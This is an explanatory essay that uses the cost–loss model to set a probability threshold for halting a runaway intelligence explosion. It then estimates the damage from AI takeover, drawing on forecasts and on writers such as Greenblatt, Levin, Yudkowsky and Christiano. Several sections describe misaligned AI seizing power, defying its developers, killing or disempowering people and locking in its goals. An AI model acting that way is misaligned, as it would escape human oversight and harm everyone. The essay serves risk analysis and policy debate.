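# How large is the loss from failing to halt a runaway intelligence explosion in time?

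## How the size of the loss sets the point at which to halt

An intelligence explosion, often called recursive self-improvement, is AI progress that speeds itself up because AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes a process in which AI systems take over meaningful parts of designing and training their successors, and each generation may build the next faster than people could on their own. The explosion becomes a runaway when people can no longer steer it.

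A halt is a stop to the development of more capable AI, begun early enough to affect the outcome. The AI that people already use could keep running. *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, includes one version. The government would order companies to stop improving their most capable models, including those kept for internal use, and would enforce the order by making companies spend all their computing power on running existing models for customers. Some progress would continue, because companies could stockpile training data before the halt and engineers could keep making existing models cheaper to run.

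A short delay has a much smaller effect. In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, delayed training its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company's other research continued. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that this six-week delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which is probably a slight underestimate.

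The tools for anything larger do not yet exist. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build technical and governance tools for pacing AI development. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), now has 1,386 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and a co-founder of Google DeepMind, Shane Legg. The signatories believe that their companies may be close to automating AI research, and they see a real risk that AI will then improve faster than people can understand or control it. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

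Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they want the option of a pause, supported by a third party, because a company that slows down alone loses ground to less careful rivals. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The option is useful only to someone who knows when to use it. The signs of a runaway may be ambiguous while there is still time to act, so a decision-maker could halt unnecessarily or wait too long. How sure they need to be before halting depends on how much worse it is to wait too long than to halt unnecessarily.

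### The farmer and the frost

Meteorologists typically analyze this kind of choice with the cost–loss model. Suppose a farmer hears that frost may come overnight. Protecting the crop costs C whether or not frost comes. If the farmer doesn't protect it, a mild night does no damage, but a frost destroys the whole crop, a loss of L. Lazo (2004) used this example, in a two-by-two table, to introduce forecasters to the economics of their work.

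Suppose protection costs 2,000 dollars and the crop is worth 50,000. At a 10 percent chance of frost, doing nothing loses 5,000 dollars on average, so the farmer should pay the 2,000. At a 2 percent chance, doing nothing loses only 1,000 on average, so the farmer should not buy protection. The two choices cost the same on average at 4 percent, which is 2,000 divided by 50,000.

In general, the farmer should protect the crop whenever the probability of frost times L exceeds C, or equivalently, whenever the probability exceeds C/L. Carter (1972), in *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies*, credits the proof to J. C. Thompson and Glenn Brier, who published it in 1955. Thompson (1972), in *The Potential Economic Benefits of Improvements in Weather Forecasting*, calls C/L the critical ratio. A farmer who follows the rule will often protect the crop unnecessarily,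 because 24 in 25 nights with a 4 percent chance of frost have no frost. Two farmers who trust the same forecast can rightly act differently if one has more to lose.

Protection seldom prevents the whole loss, and this raises the threshold for using it. In *On the Economic Value of Ensemble Based Weather Forecasts*, Zhu, Toth and colleagues (2001) divide the loss into a part that protection would prevent and a part that it would not. The farmer loses the second part in any frost, protected or not, so it does not count in favour of protecting. Citing the meteorologist Allan Murphy (1977), they set the threshold at the cost of protection divided by the preventable loss. If covers would save 40,000 dollars of the 50,000-dollar crop, the farmer's threshold rises from 4 to 5 percent.

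The correction can be large. Thompson surveyed farms and businesses and estimated weather losses in the United States at about $12.7 billion a year, of which adequate warnings could have prevented $5.3 billion. Dividing the cost of protection by the total loss instead of the preventable loss would make the threshold less than half as high as it should be, so people would protect too often.

### The rule for a halt

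Halting a runaway intelligence explosion is like the farmer using covers against frost. C is what people give up by halting, including the benefits of the AI they do not build. D, the damage, is the value lost if the catastrophe happens, measured in the same units as C.

| | A runaway is under way | No runaway is under way |
|---|---|---|
| **Halt** | Timely halt: C, plus D if catastrophe follows anyway | False alarm: C |
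| **No halt** | Missed detection: D if the runaway ends in catastrophe | Correct restraint: no cost |

The zero in the last cell is a simplification, because AI can do harm without a runaway. A halt that also prevented such harm would be worth more than the table shows.

Three probabilities enter the calculation:

- p is the probability that a runaway is under way.
- q is the chance that a runaway ends in catastrophe if nobody halts it.
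- r is the chance that catastrophe follows even after a timely halt.

Without a halt, the expected loss is p × q × D. With one, it is C + p × r × D. Halting is the cheaper course when

p × (q − r) × D > C.

The difference q − r is the risk removed, written Δ. Dividing through gives the action threshold, the probability of a runaway above which a halt is worth its cost:

p* = C / (Δ × D).

Δ × D corresponds to the part of the crop that the covers would save. People face the remaining expected damage from a runaway, r × D, whichever course they take, so it doesn't affect the choice.

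These probabilities are easy to confuse. Someone who puts "the risk of AI catastrophe" at 3 percent may mean p × q. If q is 75 percent, their p is 4 percent, which is the number to compare with the threshold. Each probability also requires different evidence. Measurements of how fast AI research is accelerating help estimate p, and tests of whether advanced systems pursue the aims their developers intended help mostly with q. r depends on whether other countries would stop too, how long the halt would last and what researchers would do with the time.

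A high q is therefore a weak reason to halt by itself. Suppose a pessimist thinks that an unhalted runaway has a 95 percent chance of ending in catastrophe and that a halt would lower this only to 94 percent, while an optimist puts the figures at 10 and 2 percent. The optimist expects a halt to remove eight times as much risk, so for the same C and D, the optimist should halt at one-eighth of the pessimist's threshold.

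### A worked example

In an illustrative case, a halt costs 1 trillion dollars and cuts the chance of catastrophe in a runaway from 75 to 40 percent, so Δ is 0.35. The catastrophe kills all 8.3 billion people alive, and each life is valued at 1 million dollars, a round world average. The two percentages come from the AI Futures Project, which offered them as an example and stressed its uncertainty. They are the chances of an irreversible AI takeover if development proceeds at full speed and if it continues under a system of risk limits. A takeover might leave people alive, and a true halt might reduce the risk by more or less than those limits would.

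With these inputs D is 8.3 billion × 1 million dollars, or 8.3 quadrillion dollars. Multiplying by 0.35 leaves about 2.9 quadrillion that a halt would save, on average, if a runaway were under way. The threshold is then

p* = 1 trillion / 2.9 quadrillion ≈ 0.034 percent,

or about 1 in 2,900.

The expected losses on either side of that figure confirm it. At a 1 percent chance of a runaway, the expected loss is about 62 trillion dollars from carrying on and about 34 trillion from halting, including the cost of the halt. At a 0.01 percent chance, it is 0.6 trillion from carrying on and 1.3 trillion from halting, so the halt is not worth its cost. Leaving out the risk that remains after a halt would put 0.75 in place of 0.35 and lower the threshold to 0.016 percent, less than half its correct value.

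The threshold is inversely proportional to both D and Δ. It would rise tenfold, to 0.34 percent, if the catastrophe killed a tenth as many people, if each life counted for 100,000 dollars, or if a halt removed 3.5 percentage points of risk instead of 35. If D and Δ were both a tenth as large, the threshold would be 3.4 percent. If D alone were ten times larger, it would fall to 0.0034 percent. The threshold is directly proportional to the cost of a halt, so a halt costing 10 trillion dollars would require ten times the probability to justify it.

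If the loss is small enough, the threshold passes 100 percent. With the reference values for C and Δ, this happens when the damage is below about 2.9 trillion dollars, the equivalent of 2.9 million deaths. A trillion-dollar halt would then not be worth its cost even if everyone knew that a runaway had begun.

### False alarms and a decision that people may face only once

A threshold of 1 in 2,900 means tolerating a great many false alarms. In *The boy who cried wolf*, Roulston and Smith recast the fable as a cost–loss problem. The villagers spend a little effort each time they run to the hillside, and lose the flock if they stay at home when the wolf is real. Roulston and Smith suggest that the boy's mistake may have been to overestimate how rational the villagers were. If the effort of running up the hill is small enough compared with the loss of the flock, the villagers should keep answering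 after several false cries.

If a decision-maker halted every time the probability of a runaway just reached the threshold, there would be about 2,900 halts, on average, for each real runaway. At a trillion dollars each, they would cost more than the world produces in twenty years. The expected saving would be equally large, but nobody could pay for that many halts.

Carter presents the weather rule as the way to minimise expense over many decisions. A farmer faces frost every year, so good and bad nights average out, but extinction can happen only once. The rule can still guide a single choice, but only for someone willing to judge one gamble by its expected value. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* lists this attitude, known as risk neutrality, among the model's limitations, along with the assumption that every consequence can be written as a number. To address this, Richardson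 replaces money with utility, a measure of how much an outcome matters to the person deciding, so that a ruinous loss can count for more than its dollar value.

Weather forecasters had already met a version of the problem in businesses with so little capital that a short run of bad luck could bankrupt them. Carter and Thompson describe a cautious strategy for these businesses, which allows for error in the forecast and has them take protective action more often than the long-run rule would. The same caution about an irreversible catastrophe would push the threshold for a halt below 0.034 percent, while the damage done by repeated halts would push it up.

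The decision-maker must also measure p finely enough to compare it with the threshold. Zhu and colleagues found that a set of 14 parallel weather forecasts served users with very low thresholds badly, because the smallest probability it could express was too high for them. That probability was the one assigned when a single forecast in 14 predicted the event, corrected using past records of how often such predictions came true. Nobody has a record of past runaways to use for a similar correction. A decision-maker who cannot tell a 1 in 300 chance from a 1 in 30,000 chance does not know whether p is above the threshold.

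### Where people who disagree about a halt part ways

The formula helps locate real disagreements. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants AI development to slow down but calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons. Authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, which raises both the cost of a halt (C) and the risk that remains after it (r). A halt would delay the great benefits AI will bring, which also raises C. And he believes developers can build AI safely, which makes q low. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

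Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, favors pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. The slowdown would therefore probably need international agreement. On his account, q is high for a company that continues, and r depends heavily on whether the other side stops too.

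Even if the two of them settled C, q and r, they would still need a figure for D to set a threshold. The $8.3 quadrillion in the worked example comes from assuming that the catastrophe kills everyone and counting only people now alive.

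## What an unhalted runaway could do to people and to the future

The worked example assumed that everyone dies, but its percentages are the chances of an AI takeover, in which AI systems that do not share human aims gain effectively all power. A takeover might kill everyone, most people or hardly anyone. D depends on how many people die, whether the survivors could ever recover, and what the AI systems do with the world afterwards.

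### Four outcomes

| Outcome | People killed | Could humanity regain control of its future? |
|---|---|---|
| Economic or cyber disaster | None, or a small share | Yes, because it never lost control |
| Mass death with recovery | A tenth of humanity or far more | Yes, after decades or centuries |
| AI takeover with survivors | Anything from almost nobody to almost everyone | No |
| Extinction | Everyone | No |

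Forecasters think the mildest of these is more likely than not. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70 percent. They most often expected the cause to be an error in critical infrastructure or a cyberattack.

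*Probability of AI-caused disaster*, an older collection of forecasts, includes a 44 percent chance of an AI disaster costing 1 trillion dollars before 2070. A loss of that size would not justify the halt in the reference case, because the halt could begin to be worth its cost only at a loss of 2.9 trillion dollars.

Forecasters usually define a global catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. A tenth of humanity is now 830 million people, and that many deaths would change the threshold to 0.34 percent.

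*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes how AI could lead to the deaths of almost everyone, and sorts the possibilities by who means to kill: nobody, a state, an institution such as a company, a small group of people, or an AI. In the story where nobody means to kill, robots gain legal rights, take over most work and come to outnumber people as consumers and voters. Farmland then earns more under solar panels than under crops, and most people starve. In another story, governments program "red lines" into fleets of drones, and automatic counterattacks escalate into a world war that nobody can call off. In a third, a robotics company at war with several governments develops a vaccine for its own staff and then releases a pathogen.

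Only one of the five categories requires an AI that intends to kill. However, the stories don't include probabilities, and each depends on a long chain of events that people could interrupt.

### Surviving without recovering

A population can survive a disaster and regain its numbers without regaining control. Dividing disasters into extinction and everything else misses this, because it assumes that survivors can rebuild. In the Americas after 1492, disease and conquest killed perhaps nine-tenths of the population within about a century and a half. The survivors' descendants number in the tens of millions today, but because the conquerors stayed, the Aztec and Inca states never returned.

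After an AI takeover, the AI in control might never leave, age or lose interest. People could live on for centuries, perhaps comfortably, with no say in what happens to them. In Critch and Tsimerman's story of the solar panels, people lose their economic and political power years before they starve, so for a time almost everyone is alive but can no longer change the outcome. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues use the term "gradual disempowerment" for a slow loss of this kind, which can happen without anyone seizing power. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage in which they trace the risk to interactions between social systems that each drift away from human influence.

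Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, has long kept death and takeover apart. In 2023 he gave a 46 percent chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. He divided this into three parts:

- 22 points for an AI takeover, including 7 for a takeover by AI systems that earlier AI systems had built.
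- 9 points for mass death from other causes, such as more destructive wars.
- 15 points for other permanent mistakes, such as a lasting dystopia or unwise commitments.

Christiano put the chance that a takeover would kill most people within those ten years at 11 percent. On his figures, a takeover has about a one-in-two chance of killing most people, and nearly half of the total risk that most people die comes from scenarios without a takeover. He warned that his numbers change from day to day and should be treated as having "0.5 significant figures".

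In his more recent *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, from September 2026, Christiano expects that people who build superintelligence without more robust alignment will permanently lose control of it. He again treats mass death as a possible consequence, writing that "most people could die" if that happens. He puts the overall risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three.

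The order of the last three rows in the table depends on what one values. For example, a pandemic might kill half of humanity and leave the rest free, while a takeover might kill almost nobody. On a person-affecting view, which counts only harm to particular people, the pandemic is probably worse, unless life under the AI systems is dreadful. On a longtermist view, which also counts people who might live in the distant future, the takeover is probably worse, because humanity can recover from the pandemic.

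### How many people a takeover would kill

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would kill about half of the people alive, on average, with about a 25 percent chance of extinction. He describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative, but his estimate is unusually explicit, so readers can see which guesses matter.

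He defines death and extinction broadly. Death includes altering people without their consent so thoroughly that they become, in effect, someone else. It also includes scanning a person's brain and running it as software, unless the person would accept this on reflection. Extinction means the takeover leaves no human alive within 300 years.

Greenblatt describes three ways AI systems might cause deaths. They might kill people to gain or keep power, and failed takeover attempts could also kill many. Once in power, they or their successors might expand industry until the Earth became uninhabitable, for example by boiling the oceans. They might also want to kill or remake people because training had given them strong preferences about humans.

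Industrial expansion is the largest of the three in Greenblatt's estimate, and the argument there depends on how little an AI would lose by sparing people. An AI that controlled Earth could eventually use the resources of a vast region of space. Keeping people alive would probably delay its expansion by less than a month, which Greenblatt estimates would lose it well under a billionth of those resources. Keeping people only as software might reduce the total by a trillionth. An AI that cared even slightly about human survival would therefore have reason to accept that loss.

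Slight concern would do much less against the other two causes, because an AI that held back from a useful attack might give up a real chance of winning. That chance is worth far more to it than a billionth of its resources.

The AI's concern for people might come from training, or from others who would reward the AI for sparing people. Greenblatt has in mind aliens that the AI might one day meet, and partners in "acausal trade", in which parties that never communicate each do something for the other because each can predict that the other will reciprocate.

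Even then, slight concern might not be enough. An impatient AI could regard a month's delay as a serious loss. AI systems in an industrial race might be unable to agree to slow down. Or an AI might never get around to such a small priority, just as human organisations rarely get around to theirs.

Greenblatt estimates an 85 percent chance that the AI would care at least slightly about people, and a 20 percent chance that this concern would fail to protect them. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives about a 70 percent chance that people survive the expansion. He then adjusts this upwards because the AI might care much more than slightly or might not want to expand quickly. His figures for the three causes are as follows.

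| Cause | Chance of extinction | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die; about 30% of people die on average |
| Active wish to kill or remake people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if industry does not cause extinction | 5% | 25% of people die on average |

The extinction figures add up to 24 percent, which Greenblatt rounds to 25. In the other 75 percent of takeovers, he estimates that all the causes together kill about 35 percent of people. The average toll is therefore

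0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51,

or about half of humanity.

The 35 percent fits the rest of his figures. If the causes act independently, then in takeovers without extinction about 84 percent of people survive the effects of industry, 79 percent survive the fighting and 96 percent escape deliberate killing, so about 64 percent survive all three.

The 85 percent chance of at least slight concern is the weakest of Greenblatt's estimates. One reader who replied to the essay accepted the general argument but put that chance at no more than 10 to 15 percent. Using that figure and keeping Greenblatt's others raises the average toll from half of humanity to more than 80 percent.

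### The case for a higher toll

John Clark Levin, who writes about AI, admires Greenblatt's work but doubts that a takeover would kill a middling share of people. He expects either relatively few deaths or something very close to extinction. He argues that people who saw that the oceans were about to boil would fight back, so the AI would either lose early or exterminate them to remove the threat. Defences also tend to hold until they suddenly fail. In a pandemic, for example, hospitals keep deaths low until patients overwhelm them, and then deaths can jump more than tenfold.

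Levin also compares a takeover with a plane crash. Most airliner accidents kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. Few kill a third or half of the passengers, because only a narrow range of speeds and angles produces that result. Similarly, an AI would need an unlikely mixture of power and restraint to kill about half of humanity. Levin also does not expect a rogue AI to weigh its options as calmly as the one Greenblatt describes, since present systems that defy people have usually lapsed into a hallucinating or malicious persona.

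The plane crash comparison does not fit some of the ways people die. Plagues and famines have often killed a third or a half of a population, and a conqueror can stop killing when resistance ends. Levin's point about resistance is stronger, at least against the idea that people would die passively as a by-product of industry.

He estimates a 29 percent chance of extinction or of a tiny remnant living as if in a zoo, an 8 percent chance that superintelligence kills between 1 and 99 percent of people, and a 63 percent chance that it kills fewer than 1 percent. He concludes that a takeover would kill about 89 percent of people on average. Counting the first two outcomes as the takeovers and assuming that half of humanity dies in the second gives the same average, since (29 + 4) / 37 is about 89 percent.

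That calculation leaves out takeovers that kill hardly anyone. If such takeovers made up 10 of the 63 points, the average would fall to 33/47, or 70 percent. Levin and Greenblatt may therefore differ partly because they count different things as a takeover.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), are more pessimistic still. Their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky responds to the argument that a superintelligence would spare humanity because doing so would take so little of its resources. If an AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, it would give up about 4.5 parts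 in 10 billion of its energy by leaving a gap to light the Earth. Yudkowsky likens this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, which Arnault could easily afford but would refuse to give.

Greenblatt agrees with Yudkowsky that an AI with no reason to spare people would kill them all, but they disagree about how likely it is to have a reason. Christiano and Soares argued over this question in 2023. Christiano observed that humans, the only available example of an intelligent species, spend well over a millionth of their resources on what weaker creatures want. He thought a mind with many mixed preferences would probably spend at least a trillionth of its resources this way.

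Soares replied that there are many ways to "care about" weaker beings and most of them do not keep those beings alive and well. An AI with a few resources to use on humans might prefer to use them on something similar that it liked better. Even so, he was not sure he would put his confidence above 90 percent.

The human example supports both. People set aside nature reserves and campaign for the welfare of farm animals, but they have also driven many large mammals extinct. This shows that a powerful species can develop some concern for the weak. However, it is a single case, and training an AI differs greatly from evolution, so it cannot support a figure as precise as 85 percent or 5 percent.

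Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book objects that its thesis rests on three unsettled questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could overthrow humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. These questions mostly concern q, the chance that a runaway ends in catastrophe. Someone could agree with Yudkowsky and Soares on all three and still accept Greenblatt's estimate of the deaths.

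The dispute makes little difference to a decision about halting. If D counts only the deaths of people now alive, the threshold in the worked example is 0.034 percent when everyone dies, 0.039 percent on Levin's estimate and 0.069 percent on Greenblatt's. Nobody can measure the chance of a runaway precisely enough for that difference to matter much. These figures leave out harm to the survivors, who might lose their freedom or live very badly.

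### Forecasts of catastrophe and extinction

Many published estimates of AI risk are hard to use here because they combine different outcomes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that people use "doom" for extinction, for existential catastrophe and for permanent disempowerment. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10 percent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), which reports his estimate, also cites Amodei's estimate of 25 percent, but that is for things going "really, really badly". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when a 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", the median answer was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent. Neither Amodei's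 estimate nor the survey separates the risk of death from the risk of other outcomes.

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts estimated the risks of catastrophe and extinction separately. The Forecasting Research Institute, which organized the tournament, had them write out their reasons and try to persuade one another over four months. It defined catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute report these medians for the risk from AI.

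| Group and outcome | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters: catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters: extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts: catastrophe | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI experts: extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The two groups disagreed widely about the size of the risk, but much less about what share of it was extinction. In the forecasts for 2100, the median for extinction was 18 percent of the median for catastrophe among superforecasters and 25 percent among experts. For nuclear weapons, the superforecasters' share was less than 2 percent. They evidently thought an AI catastrophe was much more likely than a nuclear war to leave nobody alive. The share for AI was far smaller for 2030 than for 2100, which fits the idea that killing everyone would take more capable AI than killing many people.

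Sceptics in the tournament argued that killing everyone would be a huge logistical task, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little incentive to hunt them down. Others replied that it could use engineered diseases, nuclear weapons or technologies not yet invented. It might also make the Earth uninhabitable for reasons of its own, for example by cooling it. That would kill people in remote places without the AI having to find them, and it resembles Greenblatt's account of industrial expansion.

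Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither side materially changed the other's views. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on 38 short-range questions that resolved by mid-2025. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, so the low figures for 2030 deserve particular suspicion.

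A 2023 follow-up brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical for eight weeks of reading and discussion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that their final median probabilities of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 were 20 percent for the worried group and 0.12 percent for the sceptics. When the question covered the next thousand years, and included major falls in population and very low well-being as well as extinction, the figures were 40 and 30 percent. The sceptics doubted a quick extinction far more than they doubted that AI would eventually do severe harm. One of the two groups' main disagreements was whether killing every living person would remain difficult for an advanced AI.

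The institute's 2026 survey covered catastrophe again, with the same threshold of a tenth of humanity killed. The median expert gives a 2 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress by 2030 is slow, and 10 percent if AI by then matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. An intelligence explosion would fit the faster case. The 10 percent estimate is far below the 75 percent chance of takeover in the reference case, but the two are not directly comparable, because a takeover could kill fewer than a tenth of people and rapid progress need not be a runaway.

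Other forecasts suggest that a larger share of AI catastrophes would end in extinction or near-extinction. In Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019), the combined forecast of 241 users of the forecasting site gave a 45 percent chance that an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, would reduce the population by at least 95 percent. The range was 13 to 86 percent. In March 2026 Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 percent, with AI accounting for about 3 of those 5 percentage points, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). But a 95 percent loss would leave 415 million people, who might recover.

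Most of these forecasting questions define a catastrophe by the number of deaths, so a takeover that killed few people would not count as one. Forecasts based on deaths therefore give a lower limit on the chance of serious and permanent harm.

### Whether survivors could rebuild

The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people in about five years. The survivors kept farming, trading and holding courts, although the population did not recover until roughly the sixteenth century. Hiroshima had more inhabitants by the late 1950s than before the war. But the rest of Japan helped it rebuild, and a worldwide disaster might leave no unharmed region to help.

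Even a very large loss of life would leave many survivors. If 90 percent of humanity died, 830 million people would remain, about as many as lived in the late eighteenth century. If 99 percent died, 83 million would remain, more than were alive when people built the first cities. At a growth rate of 1 percent a year, the population would recover from a 90 percent loss in about 230 years and from a 99 percent loss in about 460.

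The philosopher William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), concludes that civilisation would probably recover even from extreme losses. Survivors would inherit domesticated crops, usable materials and a great deal of written knowledge. One of his main worries is fuel, because earlier generations have burned much of the easiest-to-reach coal and oil.

Medieval Europe may be too encouraging a precedent. Most of its people grew food near where they lived, while modern cities depend on power grids and long supply chains that could fail together. A collapse could also destroy the institutions people would need to rebuild well. Survivors might recover their numbers and technology and still end up with a much worse society.

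The more serious problem is that these precedents, such as plague, come from disasters that ended. After an AI-made pandemic, the AI systems responsible might still be running, with robots to maintain them. Even if they had stopped, the survivors might rebuild the same technology and face the same danger. The evidence for recovery therefore applies mainly to a runaway that kills many people and then fails.

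### How AI could make a bad order permanent

Oppressive governments have so far been temporary because rulers die, their successors want different things, subjects rebel and rival states invade. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could remove these sources of change. An institution could store an exact description of its goals in many places and correct any copying errors. It could staff its army and administration with AI systems that pursue those goals, and replace any that drifted. These systems need not age, and backups could restore them after a disaster. If the institution also had no serious rivals, it could plausibly pursue the same goals for millions of years or longer.

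This would work for a human dictatorship as well as for misaligned AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave a roughly 25 percent chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. Most authoritarian governments would be far from permanent, but one with advanced AI would have tools that earlier dictators lacked.

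The argument requires that one power, or a stable alliance, dominate the world and that its AI systems reliably keep their goals. Both conditions are demanding, and a takeover by poorly understood AI might meet neither. Several systems might compete, and a system whose goals differed from what its developers intended might likewise fail to give its successors the goals it intended.

That is a good reason to doubt that any particular order would last for millions of years, but a weaker reason to expect people to regain control. If one AI system displaced another, people could remain as helpless as before, so a takeover could be permanent for humanity even if no single ruler lasted.

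### How much of the future a takeover destroys

If AI killed everyone, the AI systems would still be there and could spread through space, whereas an asteroid that killed everyone would leave the Earth without a civilisation. For anyone who counts the long-run future, the size of the loss from AI therefore depends on how good the AI-run future would be compared with the one people would have made.

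Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI, thinks a future shaped by unaligned AI could be very good. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he expects that unaligned AI systems will probably be conscious and share human social and moral concepts. He sees little reason to consider them less deserving of life and liberty than people, and thinks preferring human values to theirs is largely arbitrary. He would give them legal rights. He would also give them some control of the future, as he would human children who did not share all his values.

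Nobody knows whether AI systems can be conscious. If they cannot, a galaxy full of their industry might contain no one whose life could go well or badly. AI systems could also understand moral concepts without acting on them. Barnett's comparison with children fits a gradual and lawful transfer of power much better than a takeover that kills half of humanity. Still, his argument shows that a future run by AI would not necessarily be worthless just because no humans were in charge.

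The future could also be worse than no future at all. Greenblatt thinks it unlikely but possible that training would give AI systems preferences about humans that make the universe somewhat bad overall. He also mentions that an AI might harm people to carry out a threat, which could be worse for them than death. If AI systems can suffer, a civilisation that ignored their suffering could contain far more of it than the Earth ever has.

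The comparison also depends on how well people would have done without a takeover. In *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays from the research group Forethought, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that survival alone secures little of the value that the future could have. Suppose humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving and, if it survives, achieves 10 percent of the value of the best future it could realistically reach. The expected value is then 8 percent of the best. Making survival certain would raise this to 10 percent, while making the surviving civilisation as good as possible, without changing the risk, would raise it to 80 percent.

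The low figure of 10 percent reflects how easily a civilisation could go wrong without noticing. Many past societies thought well of themselves while keeping slaves. A rich and peaceful future society might mistreat the digital minds that made up most of its population, or use the resources of space for things of little value, and one such mistake could lose most of the value it could have achieved. Someone with less demanding standards, who thinks a free and happy solar system is nearly as good as things can get, would put the figure much higher.

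This changes the size of the loss from a takeover. Suppose the best achievable future is worth 100 units and a future under human control would be worth 10. If the AI-run future is worth 2, the takeover destroys 8 units, rather than the 98 that separate it from the best future. If the AI-run future is also worth 10, there is no long-run loss, only the harm to people alive at the time. If it is worth minus 5, the takeover destroys 15 units, which is worse than the 10 lost in an extinction that leaves nothing behind.

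If the AI-run future were worth 9 instead of 2, the long-run loss would fall from 8 units to 1. The threshold for a halt would then be eight times as high for someone whose D consists almost entirely of that loss. By contrast, for someone who counts only the deaths from a runaway, switching from Greenblatt's estimate to Yudkowsky's changes the threshold by a factor of about two.

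## Pricing the lives of people alive today

If we count only people alive today, D is mostly the number of deaths multiplied by a price per life. Governments use such a price when deciding whether a safer road or cleaner air is worth the money. This price, called the value of a statistical life (VSL), is the amount people would pay to avoid a small risk of death, divided by the size of that risk.

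The OECD's *Theory and methods of mortality risk valuation* gives an example. If people would pay 50 dollars on average to lower their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, the value of a statistical life (VSL) is 50 / 0.00001, or 5 million dollars. Equivalently, 100,000 people would together pay 5 million dollars for a measure that prevents, on average, one death among them, without knowing in advance whose. The VSL does not measure what any particular person's life is worth or what anyone would pay to escape certain death.

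### How economists measure it

Economists can ask people how they would trade money against the risk of death, or observe the choices they make. In a survey, they might ask people the most they would pay for a rule that would prevent one death a year in an imaginary city of 10,000. Economists can survey almost anyone and state the risk exactly, but respondents don't have to pay the amount they name.

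Researchers can estimate the value of a statistical life (VSL) from the jobs people actually take. A dangerous job usually has to pay more than a safe one that needs similar skills. If workers accept an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death each year for an extra $1,000 a year, their VSL is $10 million. However, wages reflect the preferences only of people of working age, mostly about accidents, and only if workers know how dangerous their jobs are. Researchers also study what people pay for smoke alarms, safer cars and homes in cleaner neighbourhoods.

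Estimates of the value of a statistical life (VSL) vary widely. Among the studies the OECD describes, a survey in Kuwait put the VSL at 18 to 32 million dollars, and an analysis of Australian wages put it at about 7 to 24 million dollars, depending on the statistical model. A study of American house prices found much lower values than studies of American wages did.

US agencies rely mainly on wages to value a life. In *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, Viscusi and Masterman (2017) start from studies that use a complete count of American workplace deaths. After correcting for researchers and journals tending to leave out low or negative estimates, they value a statistical life at $9.6 million. Three federal agencies were then using between $9.4 million and $9.7 million, which is why economists often quote $10 million.

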